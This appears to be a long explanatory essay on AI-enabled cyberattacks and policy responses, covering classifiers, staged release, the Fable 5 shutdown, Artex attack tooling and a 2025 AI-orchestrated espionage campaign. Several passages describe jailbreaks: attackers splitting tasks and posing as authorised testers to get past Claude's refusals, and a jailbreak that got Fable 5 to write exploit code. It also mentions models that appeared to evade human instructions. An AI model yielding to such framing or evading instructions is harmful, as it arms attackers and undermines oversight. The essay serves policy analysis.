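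Chismon's argument applies best to changes on running systems. Defenders searching software for flaws get much the same clear signals as attackers, because the program either crashes or doesn't, and a developer can test a fix on a copy before releasing it. Attackers can also lack clear signals. For example, a spy who wants to stay inside a network for months can't easily tell whether the defender has noticed and is quietly watching. The asymmetry is therefore greatest for quick attacks that don't need to stay hidden, which are also the easiest to repeat in large numbers.

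Chismon does see uses for defensive agents now. He recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. For riskier tasks, the NCSC offers a framework that considers their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By most of these criteria, letting an agent disconnect one laptop for ten minutes would be less risky than letting it rewrite a hospital's firewall rules.

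The NCSC is meanwhile going ahead with Cyber Shield, its national network of defensive agents. It said in July that work that once took attackers weeks could now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. So the agency expects to need automated defence that one of its senior officials says is not yet ready. Until it is, Chismon wants organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way", as people who trust existing defences would also advise.

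### A return to the years of the worms

Jason Healey, who has twice worked on computer security at the White House, thinks the future of cybersecurity will resemble the early internet. In January 2003, he was on the security team of an investment bank when a worm called SQL Slammer struck. Slammer carried no malicious payload and did its damage by flooding networks with traffic as it looked for more machines. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, writes that in less than ten minutes it had scanned over 90% of the internet and infected essentially every vulnerable machine. His bank disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched the flaw.

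Slammer was one of a series of worms, which Healey cites an estimate as having caused over $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. Nearly all computers had the same flaws, so the worms could spread quickly and attackers needed to know almost nothing about their victims. Healey contrasts the worms with attacks that rely on deception, in which an intruder hides in one well-defended network to steal particular information. Deception became more important after the worm years, as the number of widespread flaws fell and professional criminals and spies became more active.

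He expects AI to reverse that change for a time by finding tens of thousands of flaws, far faster than organisations can patch them. A bank with good staff and good procedures might still suffer, as his did. His bank's experience also supports the other side of the argument, because a patch let it reconnect. This known defence worked, but the bank had not applied it before the worm hit, and the worm needed only minutes to do its damage.

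Kapoor and Narayanan use the same history to argue that society can absorb a wave of attacks without restricting the technology. Healey's account of the recovery is similar. The worst worms at his bank had exploited Microsoft's insecure software, and companies and governments pressed Microsoft to change how it worked. The company took 8,500 employees off new Windows features and spent two months training staff to write secure software. A security industry also grew up, selling layered defences. Healey expects a good outcome from AI too, eventually, once it has found the old flaws and engineers have patched them.

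The disagreement is about how much damage attacks would do before defenders recovered, and whether the recovery would go as well a second time. Microsoft could then remove a large share of the world's flaws by changing its own practices. Today many flaws are in open-source components maintained by a few volunteers, or in devices whose makers no longer update them. Ransomware gangs can also make money from infections easily, which worm authors in 2003 could not. But defenders now have a large security industry that did not exist when the worms arrived, and AI tools of their own.

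Healey expects those tools to protect people unevenly. They would mainly benefit a "security one percent" with enough money and skill, along with customers of the big AI companies and platforms. They would mostly not protect hospital equipment, industrial machinery and home routers. Many countries would have to rely on American or Chinese companies for protection, and politics could interrupt the service. Shortly before Healey wrote, the US government had briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models.

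Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. In a 2025 interview with Computer Weekly, the NCSC's founder recalled "a lot of hype in the past" about ever more catastrophes. He thought many years of sustained effort and good policy could maintain the balance between attackers and defenders, but he worried about powerful tools reaching new people.

### When effort was the only barrier

Magazines that accept stories from anybody have relied on a safeguard that nobody designed, which is that a story takes days to write. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions because so many had come from AI. It later reopened with a way of separating human from machine-written stories, though nobody knows how long it will work. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) describes the same problem at newspapers, academic journals, courts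 and legislators' offices, which all relied on the difficulty of writing to keep the volume down. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who wrote the essay, point out that the old barrier also kept out honest people who wrote poorly or couldn't pay for help, so restoring it would exclude them again.

Software projects have had this trouble with reports of security flaws, which are part of an existing defence. curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, used to pay bounties for reported flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), recalls in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that AI-written reports described functions and crashes that did not exist, and that each took a person's time to dismiss. The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. Reports then came back in large numbers, but most were good. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI,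 quotes Stenberg as saying that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and were of higher quality than ever.

Good reports take longer to check than bad ones. Stenberg cites a case from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them for half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, excluding fixes. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported that by October Google had stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

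The flood at curl also removes weaknesses, however. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws, and that the project had moved the release forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious. Each fix reduces p to zero for one route into a program used nearly everywhere. Stenberg expects the wave to slow down eventually, which fits the model in which both sides start to run out of flaws to find.

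Millions of people post online under pseudonyms and include details that could identify them, such as their job, their city or a conference they attended. A patient investigator could often have identified them, but the effort this took protected most people because few were worth it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protection holds when an AI agent does the investigating.

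The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they knew who each person was. They had a model summarise each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, for work that could take a person hours. At two hours a profile, one person working full-time would need about ten years to get through 10,000 accounts, while the agent could search them all for $10,000 to $40,000.

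Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the 67% is likely to be too high for truly anonymous accounts, because people who link to their real names probably take less care than people who want to stay hidden. They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. As far as the researchers could judge, the agent correctly identified nine of 33 interviewees and got two wrong. They stress that a skilled human would have recognised the same clues, though AI had made the work cheap enough to do to anybody.

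The researchers suggest that websites limit how quickly outsiders can collect users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. Like a lockout after wrong passwords, these measures reduce the number of attempts, but they don't protect posts that somebody has already copied. The researchers also doubt that AI companies could reliably block the searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. There is no flaw to patch, since the clues are in what people chose to write. A user can eliminate the risk only by not posting, and the forum would cease to exist if everyone did that.

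## The view that some threats need controls on AI itself

People who trust known defences and people who worry about speed both expect society to recover from its failures, as it did from the worms. Others agree about hacking and fraud but think the worst harms would leave nobody able to learn from them. This group, which includes some people who run AI companies, wants to prevent such harms by controlling what an AI model will do, who can use it, or whether a company may build it yet.

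### Harms with no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (technologies that do more good than harm) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, because nobody can check a ball's colour before drawing it or put it back afterwards.

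The paper's best-known thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take a large industrial effort to produce, but Szilard could not have known that then. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have kept such ordinary things from everyone, and other physicists would have repeated the discovery even if Szilard had kept it secret. Among billions of people, a few always want to kill as many others as they can, and any of them could have destroyed a city.

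The formula for repeated attempts shows why severity matters. Suppose a million people could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is 63%. A defence that stops 99 attempts out of 100 would work well against card fraud, because it would cut losses by 99%. But if the catastrophe would end civilisation, the same defence still leaves about a 1% chance each year that an attempt succeeds, or 39% over 50 years, and nobody could improve the defence after it failed.

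Bostrom's argument describes what would follow if a cheap, simple and devastating technology existed. He does not claim to know that one exists, only that nobody should be confident that none does. An AI model also differs from his hypothetical bomb made of glass and a battery, because a person who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still has to make it.

Bostrom's thought experiment also doesn't single out AI as the thing to control. Once everybody knows how to make an easy nuke, restricting a chatbot achieves nothing, and the remedies he considers are much more drastic, including surveillance intense enough to catch people preparing an attack in private. The case for controlling AI itself is that a model may be the last convenient place to act before that knowledge spreads.

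### Capabilities that nobody planned

Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which prompted a reply from Kapoor and Narayanan the same year, begins by praising them. Thompson agrees that new technologies normally go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, and that contests such as guns against armour normally settle into a new balance. But Thompson doubts that AI will follow these patterns because, unlike earlier transformative technologies such as cars, it may soon be able to build better versions of itself. Thompson cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that this will happen by 2028.

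According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson also argues that AI is unusual because its risks can emerge without its developers knowing. A car maker designs a car to reach a certain speed, but an AI developer has to test a model after training it to find out what it can do, and the tests cover only what somebody thought to look for. Defenders who must prepare for each new capability separately may learn of it at the same time as attackers. Thompson concludes that governments may have to ban companies from selling some products.

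Unforeseen capabilities are also a problem for upstream controls. A filter for hacking requests won't block a dangerous use that no one has imagined. The best measures against such capabilities don't depend on predicting them. Examples are backups, monitoring, giving a new model to a few users first, and waiting before relying on it. Thompson's point therefore supports caution about when to release a model more than it supports any list of forbidden requests.

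### An opponent with aims of its own

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Kapoor and Narayanan, oliviahelens argues that AI differs from earlier inventions because it can act on the world with its own mind, rather than only helping people act with theirs. AI needs no courage, its users give it goals by default, and it can hire people and other AI systems. A fuzzer does nothing until somebody runs it, but an AI system that pursued its own ends would look for another way in when a safeguard blocked it. A safeguard that withstands careless use may not withstand that kind of search.

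Kapoor and Narayanan's argument relies on people using AI tools to keep control. oliviahelens responds that in chess, people had stopped adding anything to a computer's play by about 2013, though Garry Kasparov had long maintained that a person and a computer together would beat the computer alone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this about chess and attribute it to the computer's speed, but they think that in many other fields people already perform close to the limit of what anyone could predict. oliviahelens replies that researchers had been stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

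Neither example shows whether people could contain a hostile system. Someone who can disconnect a computer doesn't have to outplay it, but they have to notice in time that something is wrong.

They also disagree about what kind of uncertainty this is. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's aims lead it to do enormous harm, by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. oliviahelens thinks AI is more like nuclear war, since the outcome depends on billions of choices that people have not made yet. If so, no measurement will settle the question, however long governments wait for one.

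There is already some evidence that systems can go beyond what people ask of them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that pressure for a slowdown has grown in recent months because models appeared to evade human instructions. But someone can believe that AI could become an adversary without supporting a slowdown. oliviahelens thinks Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be right, because it is too risky for the West to slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. The possibility that AI could become an adversary does support checking a model before its own developer uses it, since a system with its own aims could do harm inside the company without any public release.

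### Filters, vetted users and staged release

The strictest controls on use so far are probably those on two Anthropic models from June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the public version's safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model answers instead. The company also analyses past use for signs of abuse.

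Every classifier makes mistakes, so the developer has to choose which kind it prefers. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block a wide band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If someone tricks the classifier slightly, the request that gets through is likely to come from this band. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one harmful behaviour, and a "universal" jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but it thinks that making a model completely immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It hopes to make jailbreaking take more time, effort and money, so that the company has longer to notice attacks.

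The safety margin partly answers the objection that a developer cannot stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails. Blocking legitimate requests along with malicious ones is tolerable if few customers need the blocked service. The method therefore suits rare and dangerous skills such as hunting for software flaws, which most people never ask a model to do. It will do little about ordinary fraud, which relies on things nearly everyone does, such as writing emails.

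Security researchers need the blocked service, and vetting restores their access. The developer or a government checks who the user is, so access doesn't depend on a classifier's estimate of intent from a request. This is meant to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers have one as good. But a criminal may steal an approved user's login, and a small charity's only technician is unlikely to be approved.

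In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a few users first and adds more gradually, so that problems appear while there are few users and the developer can still withdraw the model. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 this way, with approval customer by customer. Staged release does not work for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

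### Licences and limits on training

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's approval before releasing a model, or the regulator could block a release that outside testers judged too dangerous. Licensing is meant to deal with competition, because a firm that holds a model back on its own may lose customers to a less careful rival. California and Congress were both considering stronger powers in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and a revised federal bill that would treat AI's ability to improve itself as a source of catastrophic risk.

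Limits on training act earlier still, because a model that was never trained cannot be stolen or escape. One version would forbid a company to train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability until its safety and security had improved to match. Another would make a company wait before using a new model to build the next one, so that people could examine each model before it influenced its successors.

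Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports all of these measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development overall. He still opposes stopping development altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the technology has great benefits.

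### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had already shown how quickly it could act. Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Late that Friday afternoon, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

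Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

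*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. Relations between the company and the administration had been bad for months, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the abilities were the problem.

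Anthropic later gave the task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the result. If the results are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk, and the order could not have kept the technique from Chinese intelligence, which could use a Chinese model.

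Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June the department restored Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the controls for everyone else, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the rest on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised to tell the government about malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

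### When an intervention is extraordinary

Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest judging such measures by three marks of an extraordinary intervention. An extraordinary intervention restricts people because of harms that are anticipated but not yet demonstrated, limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. They treat these as matters of degree, so the more of the marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

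The June shutdown order took the models away from everyone who used them, including the defenders with access to Mythos 5, although Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to actual harm. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter against the order. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff might have kept out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The review process was also limited. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The legal basis was uncertain too, because customers send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back while the model itself stays where it is. Rozenshtein and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog both question whether this counts as exporting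 anything. In *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an expert at Chatham House called Washington's approach volatile and thought it undercut safety worldwide.

Supporters of upstream control can reasonably answer that this was a bad use of a necessary power. Anthropic itself holds that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. A licensing statute would remove the complaint about bypassing normal government and let officials decide in advance what evidence they need. Anthropic and several other companies have started drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would apparently have scored low on the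 first criterion.

The other two marks remain under any licensing law, but they carry less weight for some threats than for others. Demanding a demonstrated harm makes sense for phishing, which does harm every day. It makes much less sense for an engineered epidemic, because waiting for the demonstration would mean waiting for the epidemic. A company may be a bystander to the crime when its model helps a fraudster write an email, but not when its model breaks into a hospital's systems unprompted. Amodei, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), accepts that AI companies should be liable for harms they cause through a lack of reasonable care, but he also wants regulation. Liability alone pays people only after the damage, and it is no use if the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company or leave nobody alive to sue it.

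### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. Its two main purposes, according to a paragraph by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), are to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) better against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the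 general release of new frontier models.

This delay was as precautionary as the June order, but it took away nothing that people already had, and a company needs no emergency powers to postpone its own work. It is unclear how much the delay achieves. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because only the training run stops. Research continues, so Anthropic can use six more weeks of ideas when it trains the model.

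Waiting periods do better in the same model because they slow the research itself. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept to this throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Lifland stresses that all these numbers are very uncertain.

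Two or three days is a fair estimate of how much the delay slows AI down, but that was only part of the delay's purpose. Safeguards that engineers build before a model exists protect it from the start, so six weeks of work on them could be very valuable even if the model is just as capable and arrives almost as soon.

Other critics think the approach does not go far enough. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but thinks even Anthropic's best practice is far from adequate for superintelligence. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown with China.

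### Uranium and the value of a few months

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to all such controls is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to track. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the same objection to the June order, arguing that export controls work by tracking physical goods and that software can't be tracked that way.

Bostrom draws a different conclusion from the same fact about uranium. In the easy-nukes world, the lack of a scarce ingredient makes control much harder and the danger far greater. So the lack of one for AI is a good reason to expect people to get around controls, but it doesn't make it safe to go without them. Advanced chips partly substitute for a scarce ingredient. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one, and argues that this leaves room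 for a slower pace. But this advantage would not let the US recall a model that somebody has already released.

If controls leak, they only provide a delay. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate it at a few months at most. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests a delay of about a year at most.

The value of a short delay in releasing a model depends on how much defensive work gets done during it. Suppose a new capability brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each month until defenders finish a protection against it, such as better checks on DNA orders, which takes 24 months. If the work starts at release, the chance of catastrophe before the protection is ready is about 21%. Delaying the release by three months while the work goes ahead cuts the exposure to 21 months and the chance to 19%. A year's delay cuts the chance to about 11%.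 But if defenders start only when the model is released, they still face 24 months of exposure and a 21% chance of catastrophe, however long the delay.

Developers can also repeat the delay with each new model. If vetted defenders get every new model three months before everyone else, they always have a better model than attackers who rely on public ones. Each delay is short, but the lead lasts as long as developers continue the practice and no rival releases an equally good model sooner.

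Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a delay can help defenders but deny that restriction can be the main protection. The case for delay is strongest where a defence needs only time, as with software flaws that engineers can patch. It is weakest for the kind of threat Bostrom describes, where no defence is in sight and a three-month delay would only postpone the harm. Lifland concludes that reducing the risk from superintelligent AI to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so Lifland thinks the slowdown would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

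## Do ordinary security measures stop AI-run cyberattacks?

These three views are easiest to check against events in computer security. Since the summer of 2026, criminals and spies have been breaking into organisations with software that runs AI agents, and AISI has tested some of the strongest models on a simulated network with good defences. The real break-ins mostly support people who trust known measures. The AISI test is harder to reconcile with their view, although it left out human defenders, who might have changed the result.

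### Artex and similar tools

Artex is the best-known of the attack programs. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, published it in the summer of 2026 as a free tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and Artex turns it into commands for AI agents, which do the work from surveying the target to copying its data. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so "AI-run" here means agents carry out most of the steps.

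The Artex cyberattack tool can use almost any AI model, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's Flash models (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). Those models showed no obvious safeguards once the user presented the job as a penetration test.

Li denied responsibility for other people's crimes and removed the program from the code-sharing site GitHub in October. By then others had copies, and a paid edition was on sale. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after Li took the program down. Some belong to researchers and honest testers rather than attackers, but the count still illustrates how little a developer can do to recall released software.

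### What the NCSC saw in the autumn

The NCSC based its statement of 24 November on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported since September. Attackers had used Artex and at least five similar programs to rapidly try one internet-facing system after another. Some attacks took services down, and others gave intruders a foothold that a person or an agent could use later, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

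The agency found that the weaknesses were not new and said the agents' hacking tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the search for weaknesses had improved, because the agents worked faster than people, tried everything, learned from each failure and cost little to run. Martin quotes the agency's example of a forgotten key or an unprotected API (a channel through which programs exchange data), which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. The known measures against these are simple. An organisation deletes keys it no longer uses and requires a login on every channel that leads to private data.

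The attacks were also easy for monitoring software to detect, because an agent that tries everything produces a great many failed requests. The NCSC warned, however, that future tools might be designed for stealth. Its view that best practice would have prevented nearly all of this activity strongly supports the claim that existing defences are enough if they are applied.

The agency's account is weaker evidence about how common or dangerous such attacks are. It gives no count of incidents and can describe only attacks that somebody noticed. Quiet intrusions are more likely to be missed, so the attacks may look noisier on average than they are.

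### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, detected an attack on its systems on 22 October and took several applications offline. In *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, Martin (2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting the staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand.

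The Commission has not explained how the attackers got in, so nobody outside the investigation can say which measure would have kept them out. If the case resembles the ones the NCSC saw, closing an exposed weakness would have been enough. The later layers of defence seem to have partly worked, since staff noticed the attack, contained much of it and restored most of the applications. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's own decision to disconnect the applications, and such disruption is normal with this kind of response.

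Several other facts are uncertain. Regnier would not assess the scale of the attack or confirm that it was over, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). He confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined to name it. An unnamed EU official identified Artex to Politico, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026).

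The Commission had reason to expect attacks. It had already disclosed two other incidents that year, in January and March, though officials have not connected the three. It also has help from CERT-EU, a security service for the EU's institutions. If known measures would have stopped this attack too, the case shows that even a large institution with specialist help can fail to apply them everywhere.

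### The FBI's warnings

In an alert about Artex on 13 November, the FBI said some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. They were good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services that one department had set up for itself. According to Greig, the attempts set off alarms but come too fast for defenders to keep up easily.

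The alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), gives brief details of two campaigns. In one, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they got into a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Microsoft attributed the second campaign to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

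Two-factor authentication helps against mass sign-in attempts only where a person is logging in. Programs also log in to one another with stored keys and tokens, and they can't confirm a login on a phone. The FBI says that attackers increasingly take over these machine accounts because activity from them looks like normal business. Amazon found separate China-linked groups stealing keys to AI services and using them to run the AI that searched for more keys. The remedy is to issue tokens that expire quickly and allow only one task. Engineers have long recommended this, though it is more work than switching on two-factor authentication for employees.

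The alert doesn't include the number of ConnectWise sign-ins that succeeded or details of which protections the South Korean institutions had. A second warning, from 5 December, doesn't include victims' names or the number of incidents. Around the time of the first alert, a series of outages affected Microsoft's office software, American air traffic and several large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) explains that officials did not link any of these outages to Artex, so they are not evidence of what AI-run attacks can do.

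The FBI's December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI systems in general. Most of its advice is to do familiar things more thoroughly, starting with a list of everything the organisation has connected to the internet, but two recommendations go further.

Scanning software gives a security team a long list of flaws with a severity score for each, and the team usually fixes the most severe first. That was sensible when few attackers had the patience to combine several minor flaws into a serious one. The FBI says AI-run attacks now do this quickly, and it wants organisations to start with the flaws that lie on a path to important systems, whatever their individual scores.

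The other change concerns speed. The FBI wants organisations to set up their systems to cancel stolen login details and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. Chismon's argument that defenders can't safely automate as much as attackers applies here, although isolating a single machine is among the easier actions to undo. With both changes, the FBI is asking organisations to use an old measure differently.

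### Japan's breach reports

Of these cases, only Japan's includes a count over time. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, at least roughly eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and attackers used Artex against Japanese financial institutions around the same time.

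A rise this steep is hard to explain without some real increase in attacks. But reports can grow faster than break-ins if publicity makes organisations check their systems, or if one breached supplier leads many of its customers to report. The total also doesn't show which weaknesses the attackers used, so we can't tell from it whether patching or better logins would have prevented 100 of the breaches or 800. Japan's figures are still evidence against any claim that existing defences are enough as currently applied, since hundreds of organisations evidently didn't have enough of them in place.

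### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers were using agents before Artex existed. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions.

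The attackers got round Claude's refusals by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about phishing emails would lead us to expect this. The hacking tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones, and much of the work was finding login details inside a network and trying them elsewhere. The standard defences against that are strong logins and tight limits on what each account can reach.

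Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret it had discovered. Most of the 30 or so targets apparently kept the attackers out, which could mean that their defences were good or that the model was unreliable. If the model's unreliability protected them, that protection has probably weakened since, because the models of late 2026 are much more capable. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish enough technical detail for outsiders to check.

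Anthropic, the AI provider, ended this campaign by closing the accounts after it noticed the activity in its own records. It also warned the organisations concerned. When an attacker runs Artex with an open-weight model on a private computer, no AI provider monitors the activity.

### What "preventable" leaves open

When officials call an attack preventable, they usually mean that a known measure would have closed the hole the attacker used. With that hole closed, the attacker might still have got in through another, and an AI agent can try all of them.

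The share of break-ins that involve a neglected security measure can overstate the share that best practice would have prevented. Suppose attackers target 1,000 organisations, of which 900 have neglected some basic measure and 100 have neglected none. The attackers break into 30% of the first group (270 organisations) and 10% of the second (10 organisations). An investigator who examined all 280 break-ins would find that 96% involved a neglected measure and could reasonably call nearly all of them preventable. But if the 900 had neglected nothing and been broken into at the same 10% rate as the other 100, 90 of them would still have had a break-in. Best practice would have prevented two-thirds of the 270 break-ins in that group.

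The figures are invented, and the true failure rate for careful organisations may be far below 10%. Incident reports can't be used to calculate it because they leave out the organisations that attackers tried and failed to enter. Finding out how well strong defences work requires attacking a well-defended network and recording what happens.

### What a cyber range measures

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are artificial networks. The model has to get through the whole network by planning an attack, linking many steps and recovering when one fails, whereas a simpler test might only ask it to find the flaw in a single program. Success shows the model can carry out an attack from beginning to end without help. Because the network is artificial, testers can repeat the attack as often as they like and compare models under the same conditions.

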